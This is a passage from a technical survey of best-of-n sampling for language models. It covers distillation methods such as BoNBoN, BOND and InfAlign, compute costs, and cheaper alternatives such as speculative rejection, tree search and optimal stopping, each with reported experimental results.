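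The BoNBoN experiments used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on single-turn dialogue and Reddit summarization. An open reward model chose the best and worst of eight responses and also judged the results. In dialogue, a single sample from the BoNBoN model beat one from the reference model about 85% of the time. Exact best-of-8 would win 88.9% of the time, so the trained model achieved roughly 90% of best-of-8's gain over a 50% win rate. This result measures how well the model imitates best-of-n, not whether people would prefer its answers.

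DPO and IPO had worse trade-offs between win rate and drift than BoNBoN, even when they trained on the same best and worst responses. Gui and colleagues suggest that the advantage usually reported for methods that sample during training may be artificial, since BoNBoN generates all its data in advance. They leave the question open because they didn't test any methods that sample during training.

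### Variational best-of-n: the quantile as a reward

Amini and colleagues minimize the KL in the opposite direction, KL(π_θ ‖ π_n), which averages over the trained model's own responses instead of the winners. This penalizes bad responses heavily. For n = 8, a response at the first percentile contributes about 30 nats if its probability is still the same as under the reference policy. Minimizing this divergence is the same as maximizing

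E[log π_n(y | x)] + H(π_θ)

where the average is over responses from π_θ, and H is the entropy of π_θ. Amini and colleagues also derive a simpler lower bound on this objective:

(n − 1) E[log F(y)] − KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Maximizing the bound is ordinary KL-regularized training with log F(y) as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1), where F(y) is the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower than y. If responses never repeat, the bound differs from the full objective only by the constant log n, so both have the same optimum. Training on the bound and training on the full objective also performed very similarly in experiments.

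PPO can maximize either version, given an estimate of F. To get this estimate, the team draws M responses to each prompt from the reference policy before training and scores them. The estimate of F(y) is the share that score below y. A larger n requires no extra samples, because n is only a coefficient in the objective.

The number of samples still limits how precisely training can target a large n. About 63% of best-of-100 winners come from the top 1% of responses, but a sample of 200 contains only about two responses from that range. A response that scores below all M samples has an estimated quantile of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. For summarization, the team fitted a smooth curve to the estimates.

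A statistical test found no difference between estimates from 250 and 600 samples on any of 5,000 prompts. But the same test detected a difference for only 6% of prompts when the smaller estimate used five samples, so finding no difference is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate. Better evidence comes from a training experiment with n = 10, in which quantiles from 32 samples per prompt gave results competitive with those from larger samples. Computing the 32-sample quantiles took ten minutes on one GPU.

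In the first main experiment, a GPT-2 model wrote film reviews and a classifier rewarded positive sentiment. Amini and colleagues trained models with many settings, including n from 1 to 512 for their own method. They identified the models for which no other model had both a better result and a lower KL. The table shows each method's share of those models.

| Method | Win rate against KL | Average reward against KL |
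|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 33% or less* |
| PPO | 4% | 33% or less* |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

\* The exact shares are 10% for DPO and 33% for PPO.

Exact best-of-n did better than all the trained models. The shares measure how often each method reached the frontier, not how large its lead was.

The second experiment trained Pythia-2.8B to summarize Reddit posts, with a separate 6.9-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. Exact best-of-100 again had the highest win rates. Variational best-of-n came closest, clearly beating PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 and roughly matching it at 0.75 and 1. For one post at a temperature of 0.5, the reward scores were 3.1 for the starting model's summary, 4.6 for PPO's, 6.8 for variational best-of-n's and 9.2 for exact best-of-100's. Variational best-of-n recovered about 60% of best-of-100's gain on that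 post, but a single post is weak evidence about the average.

The comparison with PPO was not at matched KL. Amini and colleagues treat n = 100 as equivalent to β = 0.05, but their own formula, n = 1/β + 1, gives n = 21. The two methods also use rewards on different scales, so the same β wouldn't produce the same KL.

### BOND: both directions and a moving anchor

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, combine the two directions in a weighted average called the Jeffreys divergence:

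(1 − β) KL(π_n ‖ π_θ) + β KL(π_θ ‖ π_n)

Here β is a weight between 0 and 1. The first term amounts to supervised training on winners, and the second to reinforcement learning with the log-quantile reward. The team tested three weights on news summarization with a T5 model, imitating best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16. Only equal weighting kept both divergences low. It also raised the reward quantile about as much as the second term alone did, and more than supervised training did.

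To avoid sampling large batches, BOND repeatedly trains the model to imitate best-of-n with a small n. After each round, the trained model becomes the new anchor, which generates the candidates for the next round. With perfect imitation, ten rounds of best-of-2 would equal best-of-1024. In the T5 experiments, models that imitated a fixed n stopped improving, while repeated rounds with n = 2 or 4 kept raising the reward. Both approaches had essentially the same trade-off between reward and KL.

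The practical version, J-BOND, needs only three responses per prompt at each step:

1. Draw two responses from the anchor and one from the current model.
2. Apply the supervised loss to the better anchor response.
3. Give the current model's response a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor responses, and zero otherwise. Update the model with this reward and a KL penalty toward the anchor.
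4. Move the anchor's weights a small fraction of the way toward the current model's.

With the number 16, the crude reward is correct on average for a median response. A median response scores below both anchor responses a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is −(log 16)/4 = log(1/2), which is the logarithm of its quantile. Fully optimizing this reward with the KL penalty that corresponds to n = 2 would give a win rate of 67.6% against the anchor, compared with 66.7% for exact best-of-2.

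Sessa and colleagues tested J-BOND on Google's Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. On the 7B model, it traded off reward against KL better than Reinforce did at any of four penalty strengths. Moving the anchor gradually gave the same reward as replacing it every 50 steps, with much less drift. Google also used J-BOND to train Gemma 1.1, whose 7B version outperformed Mistral 7B v0.2 on safety and instruction following, though that result reflects the whole training pipeline.

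The Gemma experiments didn't include exact best-of-n, so they don't show how much of the gain from best-of-n a single sample from the trained model recovered. J-BOND has no fixed n, which Sessa and colleagues present as an advantage because the developer doesn't have to choose a penalty strength in advance. The developer still has to decide when to stop, since each additional round increases the effective n. Sessa and colleagues also conjecture that a rank-based reward is more resistant to reward hacking, but using ranks doesn't help when the reward model ranks a bad response highest.

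### Training for best-of-n at inference

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that a model trained to supply candidates for best-of-n, rather than a single good sample, learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones.

An invented example shows why the two goals can require different models. The table compares each of three trained policies with the reference policy, first using one sample from each and then using best-of-4 for both.

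| Trained policy | KL (nats) | Win rate, one draw each | Win rate, best-of-4 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers between the 75th and 85th percentiles | 2.30 | 80% | 48% |
| Has density 2.5u^1.5, like best-of-n with n = 2.5 | 0.32 | 71% | 71% |
| Answers from the top tenth 40% of the time, otherwise from the rest | 0.31 | 65% | 79% |

The first policy's answers are reliably good but never excellent, so taking the best of four adds little, and it loses slightly more than half its comparisons with best-of-4 from the reference policy. The second and third policies have nearly the same KL. The third gives more poor answers, so it ranks below the second on single draws, but it ranks above the second under best-of-4, which usually discards those answers.

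Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, derive the best policy for this setting. If F(u) is the probability that one response from the trained policy falls below quantile u, its win rate with best-of-n on both sides is

1 − n ∫₀¹ F(u)^n u^(n−1) du

They prove that KL-regularized training can still find the optimum if it uses a transformed reward:

Φ(u) = −n² ∫ᵤ¹ F(v)^(n−1) v^(n−1) dv

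The reward depends on the policy through F, so they solve for the two together by iteration. When the policy stays close to the reference, F(v) is nearly v, and the reward reduces to u^(2n−1), apart from a constant and a scale factor. For n = 1 this is u, the usual reward for maximizing win rate. For n = 4 it is u⁷, which is 0.01 at the median, 0.48 at the 90th percentile and 1 at the top. Improving a bad response to a mediocre one therefore raises this reward very little, but it raises the log-quantile reward a great deal.

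Balashankar and colleagues estimate each response's quantile u from 100 reference samples per prompt, use exp(10u) as the reward for best-of-4, and train with PPO. They tested the method on PaLM-2 S against baselines including BoNBoN and BOND, with a larger reward model as the judge. Across a range of KL penalties, best-of-4 win rates were up to 3% higher than the strongest baseline's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarization. Rewards designed for n = 2 and n = 4 also beat the baselines at n = 32, so the developer doesn't need to know n exactly.

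The same approach can prepare a model for attackers who try many times and keep the most harmful response. The reward must then focus on the bottom of the ranking. This raised the harmlessness win rate by up to 5% when both models returned their worst response.

Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, directly maximize the expected reward of the response that best-of-n returns. With right-or-wrong answers and a perfect verifier, that reward is 1 − (1 − p)^n for a prompt the model solves with probability p. Its gradient is the gradient of p multiplied by

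n(1 − p)^(n−1)

For n = 32, the multiplier is 23 at p = 1%, 1.2 at p = 10% and almost zero at p = 50%. Training therefore concentrates on hard prompts, because the model will almost certainly solve the others at least once in 32 attempts.

With Gemma 2B, this kind of training raised best-of-32 accuracy on MATH from 26.8% to 30.8%. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts rose from 60.0% to 67.0%. On HumanEval, the share of problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 61.6% to 67.1%. Before training, best-of-32 returned a correct answer for fewer than half of the MATH problems that had one among the candidates. A perfect verifier would therefore have raised the original model's accuracy to 60.0%, a much larger gain than the training produced.

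## What best-of-n costs and how to cut the cost

Best-of-n distillation replaces many draws per query with a single draw from a trained model. The compute this saves depends on how much the extra draws use and how many of them a better sampling algorithm could avoid.

### The cost of one query

A language model processes the prompt in one pass, then generates the response one token at a time, with another pass for each token. Best-of-n needs to process the prompt only once because all n responses can share the stored result, as they did when the Llama 3 team used PagedAttention. The model must still generate n responses, and the reward model must score each one.

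A useful unit of computation is the token-equivalent, which is the amount needed to pass one token through the model once. The table is for a 1,000-token prompt, 500-token responses and a reward model the same size as the generator.

| Work, in token-equivalents | One response | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator reads the prompt | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Generator writes the responses | 500 | 8,000 |
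| Reward model reads the prompt | 0 | 1,000 |
| Reward model reads the responses | 0 | 8,000 |
| Total | 1,500 | 18,000 |

Best-of-16 takes 12 times as much compute as generating one response here. If the reward model rereads the prompt for every response, the ratio rises to 22. A smaller reward model lowers the ratio, and so do longer prompts, as long as the policy and the reward model each read the prompt only once.

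To convert tokens into arithmetic operations, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *TreeBoN*, use the estimate

operations per token ≈ 2 × (parameters + 2 × layers × width × context length)

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this gives about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. Best-of-128 with 384-token responses then takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, half of them for scoring. The estimate is somewhat high for short texts because it assumes that every token attends to a full context of 8,192 tokens.

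Memory is also a constraint, because the key-value cache has to hold every unfinished response and so grows with both n and response length. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) found in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* that they could complete at most 120 responses at once on an H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Best-of-480 needed either four GPUs or four times as long on one.

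Below that limit, waiting time grows much more slowly than computation. At each step the GPU reads all the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic for a single response. It reads them only once for the whole batch, so a step for 16 responses takes little longer than a step for one. On a busy server, however, other users' requests would have filled the unused capacity, so the operator still pays for most of the extra computation.

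The user also has to wait for the longest response to finish. If lengths are roughly normal with a mean of 500 tokens and a standard deviation of 150, the longest of 16 responses averages about 765 tokens. The system can't show any text until the reward model has scored every response, whereas an ordinary chatbot shows its answer as it generates it.

Computation grows in proportion to n, but for Gaussian scores with standard deviation σ, the expected gain is at most σ√(2 log n). Increasing n from 1 to 4 takes about 3 extra draws per standard deviation of reward gained. This rises to 16 draws when going from 4 to 16, 84 from 16 to 64, and about 1,040 from 64 to 1,000. A method that matches best-of-1000 with a tenth of the computation therefore scores only about 0.7 standard deviations higher than best-of-100, which uses the same amount of computation.

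### When training pays for itself

A developer who expects many queries can do the selection once, during training. Suppose the developer generates 16 responses of 500 tokens for each of 100,000 prompts, or 800 million tokens, and then fine-tunes for one pass on the best response to each prompt. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as a forward pass, because calculating the weight updates takes about twice as much as running the model. Training on the 50 million tokens of selected responses therefore adds the equivalent of generating 150 million tokens, for a total of 950 million.

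Best-of-16 at inference generates 7,500 more tokens per query than a single response. Training therefore saves as much compute as it uses after about 127,000 queries, which a service with a million queries a day would receive in about three hours.

Response length cancels out of this calculation if it is the same in training and in use. The break-even number of queries is

training prompts × (n + 3)/(n − 1)

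This is 1.27 queries per training prompt for n = 16, and it approaches one as n grows.

The calculation leaves out scoring, but including it changes the result little. With a reward model as large as the generator, the initial compute rises to 1.75 billion token-equivalents and the extra compute per query to 15,500, so the break-even point falls to about 113,000 queries.

The assumption that one sample from the trained model is as good as best-of-16 matters much more. Models trained on selected responses often fall well short of best-of-n, as they did in the RAFT experiments. If the trained model only matches best-of-4, training should be compared with best-of-4, which uses 1,500 extra tokens per query. Training then breaks even only after about 633,000 queries.

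Developers also rarely get the training settings right on the first attempt. Ten training runs on the same samples would raise the original break-even point from 127,000 queries to about 307,000. A new reward model would also require new training, while best-of-n can use the new reward model immediately. But offline sampling is usually cheaper per token than answering users, because the developer can keep every batch full.

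### Dropping weak candidates early

Best-of-n finishes every response, including those that look poor after a few sentences. Speculative rejection, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, works as follows:

1. Start many more responses than the GPU could hold at full length.
2. When memory is nearly full, score all the unfinished responses with the reward model.
3. Drop the lowest-scoring fraction α and continue the rest.
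4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 whenever memory fills up again.
5. Return the completed response with the highest score.

Suppose a GPU has room for 60,000 response tokens, enough for 120 responses of 500 tokens. If it starts 3,840 responses and drops half at each cut, the cuts come after about 16, 31, 63, 125 and 250 tokens, and 120 responses reach the end. The process generates 210,000 tokens and the reward model reads 360,000, for a total of 570,000. Full best-of-3840 would take 3.84 million, nearly seven times as many. The drawback of the cuts is that they remove half the candidates after only about 16 tokens.

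Sun and colleagues tested the method on instructions from AlpacaFarm. With the Llama-3-8B base model and a reward model based on Mistral-7B, the method on one GPU reached a reward that best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach in a similar time. The method helped less with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose shorter responses left less time to cut candidates. A smaller α gave higher final scores but took slightly longer.

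Some of the measured speed-up may come from differences in software. The best-of-n baseline used the standard generation function from Hugging Face's Transformers library, while speculative rejection ran on an engine the team had built for it. In a related test, Sun and colleagues attribute part of an unexpectedly large speed-up to the library's inefficient handling of Mistral-7B. The speed-up could be smaller if best-of-n ran on a modern serving engine.

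They also asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare the responses with those from best-of-120, using a different reward model for selection.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-480 | 61.3% | 58.9% | 50.5% |
| Best-of-1920 | 75.2% | 60.6% | 51.9% |
| Best-of-3840 | 76.1% | 59.2% | 53.4% |
| Speculative rejection, α = 0.5 | 69.4% | 73.6% | 55.5% |

Speculative rejection fell short of best-of-1920 with Mistral-7B. Higher rewards alone don't easily explain its lead with Llama-3-8B, because the win rate of best-of-n had already levelled off near 60%. Early scoring may have selected for some quality that GPT-4 Turbo rates highly. The lead could also be due to chance, since each win rate comes from about 100 prompts and has a standard error of roughly five points.

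### How much an unfinished answer reveals

Early rejection depends on how well the score of a partial response predicts the final score. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a request for help hacking into a bank account. One response began by refusing, scored 2.92 at that point, and finished at 8.19. Another began to explain how hackers work, scored −1.88, and finished at −0.50. A safety problem often shows in the first sentence, but it may be hard to tell from the opening of a proof whether the proof is correct.

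A simple model shows how much the early scores need to reveal. Suppose one cut after 16 tokens keeps the top 120 of 3,840 responses, both partial and final scores are normal, and the two have correlation ρ. The expected gain of the best finished response, in standard deviations, is approximately:

| Correlation ρ | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 2.1 |
| 0 | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 3.6 |

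This procedure takes about as much compute as best-of-240, which gains 2.8, so the cut is worthwhile if the correlation is a little over 0.1. If the early scores are pure noise, the result is the same as best-of-120 and the extra openings are wasted. The method does serious harm only when early scores correlate negatively with final scores.

Developers normally train reward models on complete responses, so scores for partial responses may be misleading. After 16 tokens, an answer that starts with careful definitions may look evasive, while a confident false answer looks finished. Sun and colleagues found positive correlations between partial and final scores in a sample of 100 prompts. Qiu and colleagues, however, report little correlation when a response was a third of its full length, even if the partial text ended at a natural break. The two teams used different reward models, and Qiu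 and colleagues looked at responses within a search tree, so the results don't directly contradict each other. A developer would have to measure the correlation for their own reward model and prompts.

Qiu and colleagues also compared an earlier version of speculative rejection with best-of-16 at equal numbers of generated tokens. The earlier version won 49.7% of comparisons with a limit of 192 tokens per response and 48.8% with a limit of 384. It dropped only 30% of the candidates, which saved enough tokens to start with 19 responses instead of 16. Under the Gaussian model, even a perfect early score would have added only 0.08 standard deviations of reward, so a tie was likely. The test therefore provides little evidence about the version that starts with thousands of responses.

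### Selecting block by block

Blockwise best-of-K uses the computation freed by discarding candidates to improve the text it keeps, which an early cut doesn't do. The model generates K short continuations of the text so far, a scorer picks one, and the process repeats from there until the response is complete.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, avoid the problem of scoring unfinished text by training a scorer specifically for it. Their prefix scorer V estimates the average final reward if the reference policy completes the response from its current point. They give two ways to train it:

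- Sample complete responses from the reference policy and train V to predict the final reward from every prefix. Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average outcome, which is the quantity V should estimate.
- Train V at each token to match its own average prediction one token later, weighted by the reference policy's probabilities, and use the actual reward only at the end. This method can learn from existing responses that came from another source.

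For the same K, blockwise selection generates about as many tokens as ordinary best-of-K, but the system can show the user the first block as soon as it chooses one, instead of waiting for K complete responses. Mudgal and colleagues also report that, with a K up to ten times smaller, blockwise selection reached the same reward as best-of-K.

The saving comes from choosing many times within each response. Suppose a response has 16 blocks, its reward is the sum of 16 independent normal contributions with equal variance, and the prefix scorer is perfect. Choosing the best of four continuations at each block raises the expected total reward by 4.1 standard deviations. Ordinary best-of-4 raises it by 1.03, and matching the blockwise result would take about 30,000 complete responses. Real rewards don't divide this neatly, which may be one reason the reported saving is closer to tenfold.

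This efficiency removes a safeguard. Ordinary best-of-n usually stays close to the reference policy because going further costs too much. For blockwise selection, Mudgal and colleagues give the bound

KL ≤ [log K − (K − 1)/K] × number of blocks

With K = 4 and 16 blocks, the bound is 10.2 nats, compared with 0.64 for ordinary best-of-4. In the example above, best-of-30,000 would have a KL of about 9.3 nats, so blockwise selection achieves the same reward with much less computation but no less drift. A developer who treats K = 4 as mild selection could overoptimize. Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparisons to KL values below 10 because they expected significant overfitting beyond that point.

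*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) tests exactly these numbers. It generated responses of up to 256 tokens to 1,024 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and measured the lowest of several rewards. Choosing among four continuations every 16 tokens gave a higher worst-case reward than best-of-16, with about a quarter of the generated tokens. But the comparison favours choosing every 16 tokens, because that method can drift further from the original model than best-of-16, whose KL bound is only 1.84 nats.

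Beirami and colleagues compare reward at equal KL and say that blockwise selection generally reaches similar trade-offs with a tenfold smaller n. That is the fairer way to describe the saving. Blockwise selection reduces the compute needed for a given amount of optimization, but it doesn't make the reward model more reliable.

The method can also commit to a block too early. Every later continuation contains the accepted block, so a false statement in the second sentence stays in the response. Keeping several partial responses at once reduces this risk.

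### Searching a tree

TreeBoN, the method of Qiu and colleagues, keeps several openings and branches from each of them. Their usual setup had 128 candidates, four layers and four children per parent:

1. Generate the first quarter of 128 responses.
2. Score them and keep the best 32.
3. Generate four continuations of each, which brings the number back to 128.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the responses are complete.
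5. Return the response to which the reward model gives the highest score.

Each layer generates 128 segments, each a quarter of the full length, so the total token count matches that of best-of-128. Children of the same parent can share its stored results, which saves memory.

For the partial scores, Qiu and colleagues use a second language model that someone has already trained with DPO. The solution to KL-regularized training makes this possible. Since the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z, the reward equals

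r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so comparing the two models' probabilities is enough to rank responses by reward. Earlier work showed that the same comparison, summed over the tokens written so far, estimates the value of an unfinished response. TreeBoN weights this sum so that early tokens count more.

GPT-4 chose TreeBoN's responses over best-of-128's in roughly 60% to 65% of comparisons on four sets of prompts, with a limit of 192 tokens per response. Each set had 100 prompts, and the standard errors over three runs were nearly three points. With only eight candidates and 6.3% of the computation, TreeBoN still won 55% of comparisons against best-of-128. This lead is less than two standard errors, so it's better evidence that the two were about equally good than that the smaller search was better.

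Most of the advantage over best-of-128 came from the partial score. When Qiu and colleagues kept the tree but replaced the DPO score with an ordinary reward model, that advantage nearly disappeared. The DPO score wasn't enough without the tree either. When they used it to pick among complete responses, it beat the reward model at 192 tokens but did much worse at 384.

The comparison with best-of-128 counts the compute used to run the DPO model but not the compute used to train it. A developer who has a DPO model could also sample from it directly. Qiu and colleagues partly address this by comparing TreeBoN with a DPO model decoded by beam search, which keeps the most probable partial responses. TreeBoN won 55% of comparisons at 192 tokens and 58% at 384, using half as many candidates as beam search. But beam search is often a poor way to generate open-ended text, and best-of-n from the DPO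 model would have been a stronger baseline.

A length limit can greatly affect such comparisons, as in tests on GSM8K mathematics problems where a separate model scored each reasoning step. With 128 candidates and a limit of 192 tokens, TreeBoN solved 51.0% of problems and best-of-n solved 43.7%. With 384 tokens, they solved 95.7% and 97.3%, a difference within the noise. The tree helped when the limit cut off many solutions, but raising the limit helped far more.

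### Giving some prompts more samples

Using the same n for every prompt wastes draws. If a verifier checks the answers and the model solves a prompt with probability p, draw k + 1 produces the first correct answer with probability p(1 − p)^k. Giving each draw to the prompt where this probability is highest maximizes the expected number of prompts solved on a fixed budget.

If a model solves half the prompts in a set 50% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, eight draws per prompt find a correct answer to 78.3% of the prompts. Using four draws for each easier prompt and 12 for each harder one raises this to 82.8% with the same total number of draws.

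Harder prompts shouldn't always get more draws. If p is zero, every draw is wasted, and if p is very small, the draws may be more useful on other prompts. The allocator therefore has to distinguish prompts the model occasionally solves from those it never solves, but a few failed draws look the same in both cases.

With a reward model, the benefit of extra draws on a prompt depends on how widely the scores vary. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half. Using 8 draws per prompt for the first group and 24 for the second gives the same average reward as best-of-18 on every prompt, but takes an average of 16 draws, about 11% fewer. The reduction is modest because the average reward rises slowly with n. The benefit may also not be real if scores vary widely on some prompts only because the reward model is unreliable there.

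### Stopping when another draw isn't worth its price

A developer can also decide during sampling how many samples to draw. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat this as a version of the Pandora's box problem, in which each box costs money to open and contains a random prize. The player has to decide when to stop opening boxes and may keep the best prize found so far.

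If the best score so far is m, another draw improves it by max(0, r − m) on average. The draw is worth its cost c only if this average is greater than c. The optimal rule is therefore to stop at the first score above the threshold τ that satisfies

E[max(0, r − τ)] = c

The threshold doesn't depend on how many responses the system has already drawn, because that cost is gone either way.

If scores are Gaussian and each draw carries a penalty of 0.01 standard deviations, the rule accepts the first response that scores more than 1.94 standard deviations above the mean. About 2.6% of draws do, so the rule takes 38 draws on average. The accepted response has an average score of 2.32, compared with 2.14 for best-of-38. A lower threshold would match best-of-38 with about 24 draws on average, or 36% fewer, because the rule stops as soon as a response scores high enough instead of always taking a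 fixed number of draws.

This saving has two drawbacks. At equal reward, the stopping rule's KL is about half a nat higher than best-of-38's. The rule is also slower if the system draws one response at a time, and one prompt in 20 would need more than 70 draws. Drawing in batches of eight reduces the average wait to 3.5 rounds but raises the average number of draws to about 28.

In practice, nobody knows the distribution of scores for a new prompt. Kalayci and colleagues estimate it during sampling:

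1. Draw a minimum number of responses and score them.
2. Take the exponential of each score and fit an exponential distribution to the values above the median.
3. Use a cautious estimate of the 99th percentile as the benchmark for a good response.
4. Convert scores into acceptance rates relative to this benchmark, and calculate the stopping threshold from an optimistic estimate of the distribution.
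5. Stop if the best response so far reaches the threshold. Otherwise, draw another response and update the estimates.

The acceptance rate is twice the Bradley-Terry probability that a person would prefer the response to one at the benchmark, up to a maximum of 1. A response one point below the benchmark has an acceptance rate of 54%. This rate puts prompts with different score ranges on a common scale, and it does not increase for scores above the benchmark.

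The optimistic estimate in step 4 makes the algorithm continue while the quality of the remaining responses is uncertain. Kalayci and colleagues prove that if scores follow an exponential distribution, the algorithm's loss relative to a player who knows the distribution is on the order of the mean score, ignoring logarithmic factors. The guarantee requires a confidence bound to hold and doesn't cover other distributions.

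They tested the method with four language models, two reward models and 200 prompts. For each combination, they used 960 responses in 100 random orders. For targets of at least 75% acceptance, the method needed 15% to 35% fewer responses than best-of-n with the same average acceptance rate, with the largest reduction at the strictest targets. When both methods drew the same number of responses on average, the method's responses scored higher than those of best-of-n in more than 54% of comparisons at most cost settings, counting ties as half.

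These results probably understate the benefit over using one n for all prompts, because the baseline's n was matched to the adaptive method on each prompt. The comparisons therefore measure only the benefit of stopping at the right time for a given prompt. However, the same reward model selected and scored the responses, so the experiments don't show whether people would find the results equally good.

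A stopping rule also can't detect when further selection is harmful, because it relies on the proxy reward. Avoiding overoptimization requires some known outcomes, as in the method Schweisthal and colleagues developed for choosing n.

With a reliable verifier, stopping early is simple. The system stops at the first correct answer and succeeds exactly as often as if it had drawn all n. With a limit of 16 draws, it needs on average 11.2 draws if 5% of answers are correct, and two if half are.

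### Scoring without a separate reward model

In the opening example, the reward model accounted for half of the computation, so removing it would save at most half. It would save a smaller share of the waiting time, because a reward model can process a whole response at once while the generator has to generate it token by token.

The substitute that needs the least extra computation is the probability that the language model gives its own text, which the system already calculates during generation. Qiu and colleagues tried a similar signal, the DPO model's log-probability of the text, for choosing branches in TreeBoN. The win rate against best-of-128 was 21.7%, and dividing the log-probability by length raised it only to 22.0%. Using the ratio of the DPO model's probability to the starting model's raised the win rate to about 62%. A high probability may only mean that the text is predictable,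 and the ratio removes much of this effect by measuring how much preference training raised the probability.

The language model can also learn to evaluate its own attempts. Kalayci and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Manvi, Singh and Ermon in which the model predicts, even partway through an attempt, whether it could do better with another. These predictions can replace both the reward model and the rule for choosing n, but they may miss the very mistakes the model tends to make.
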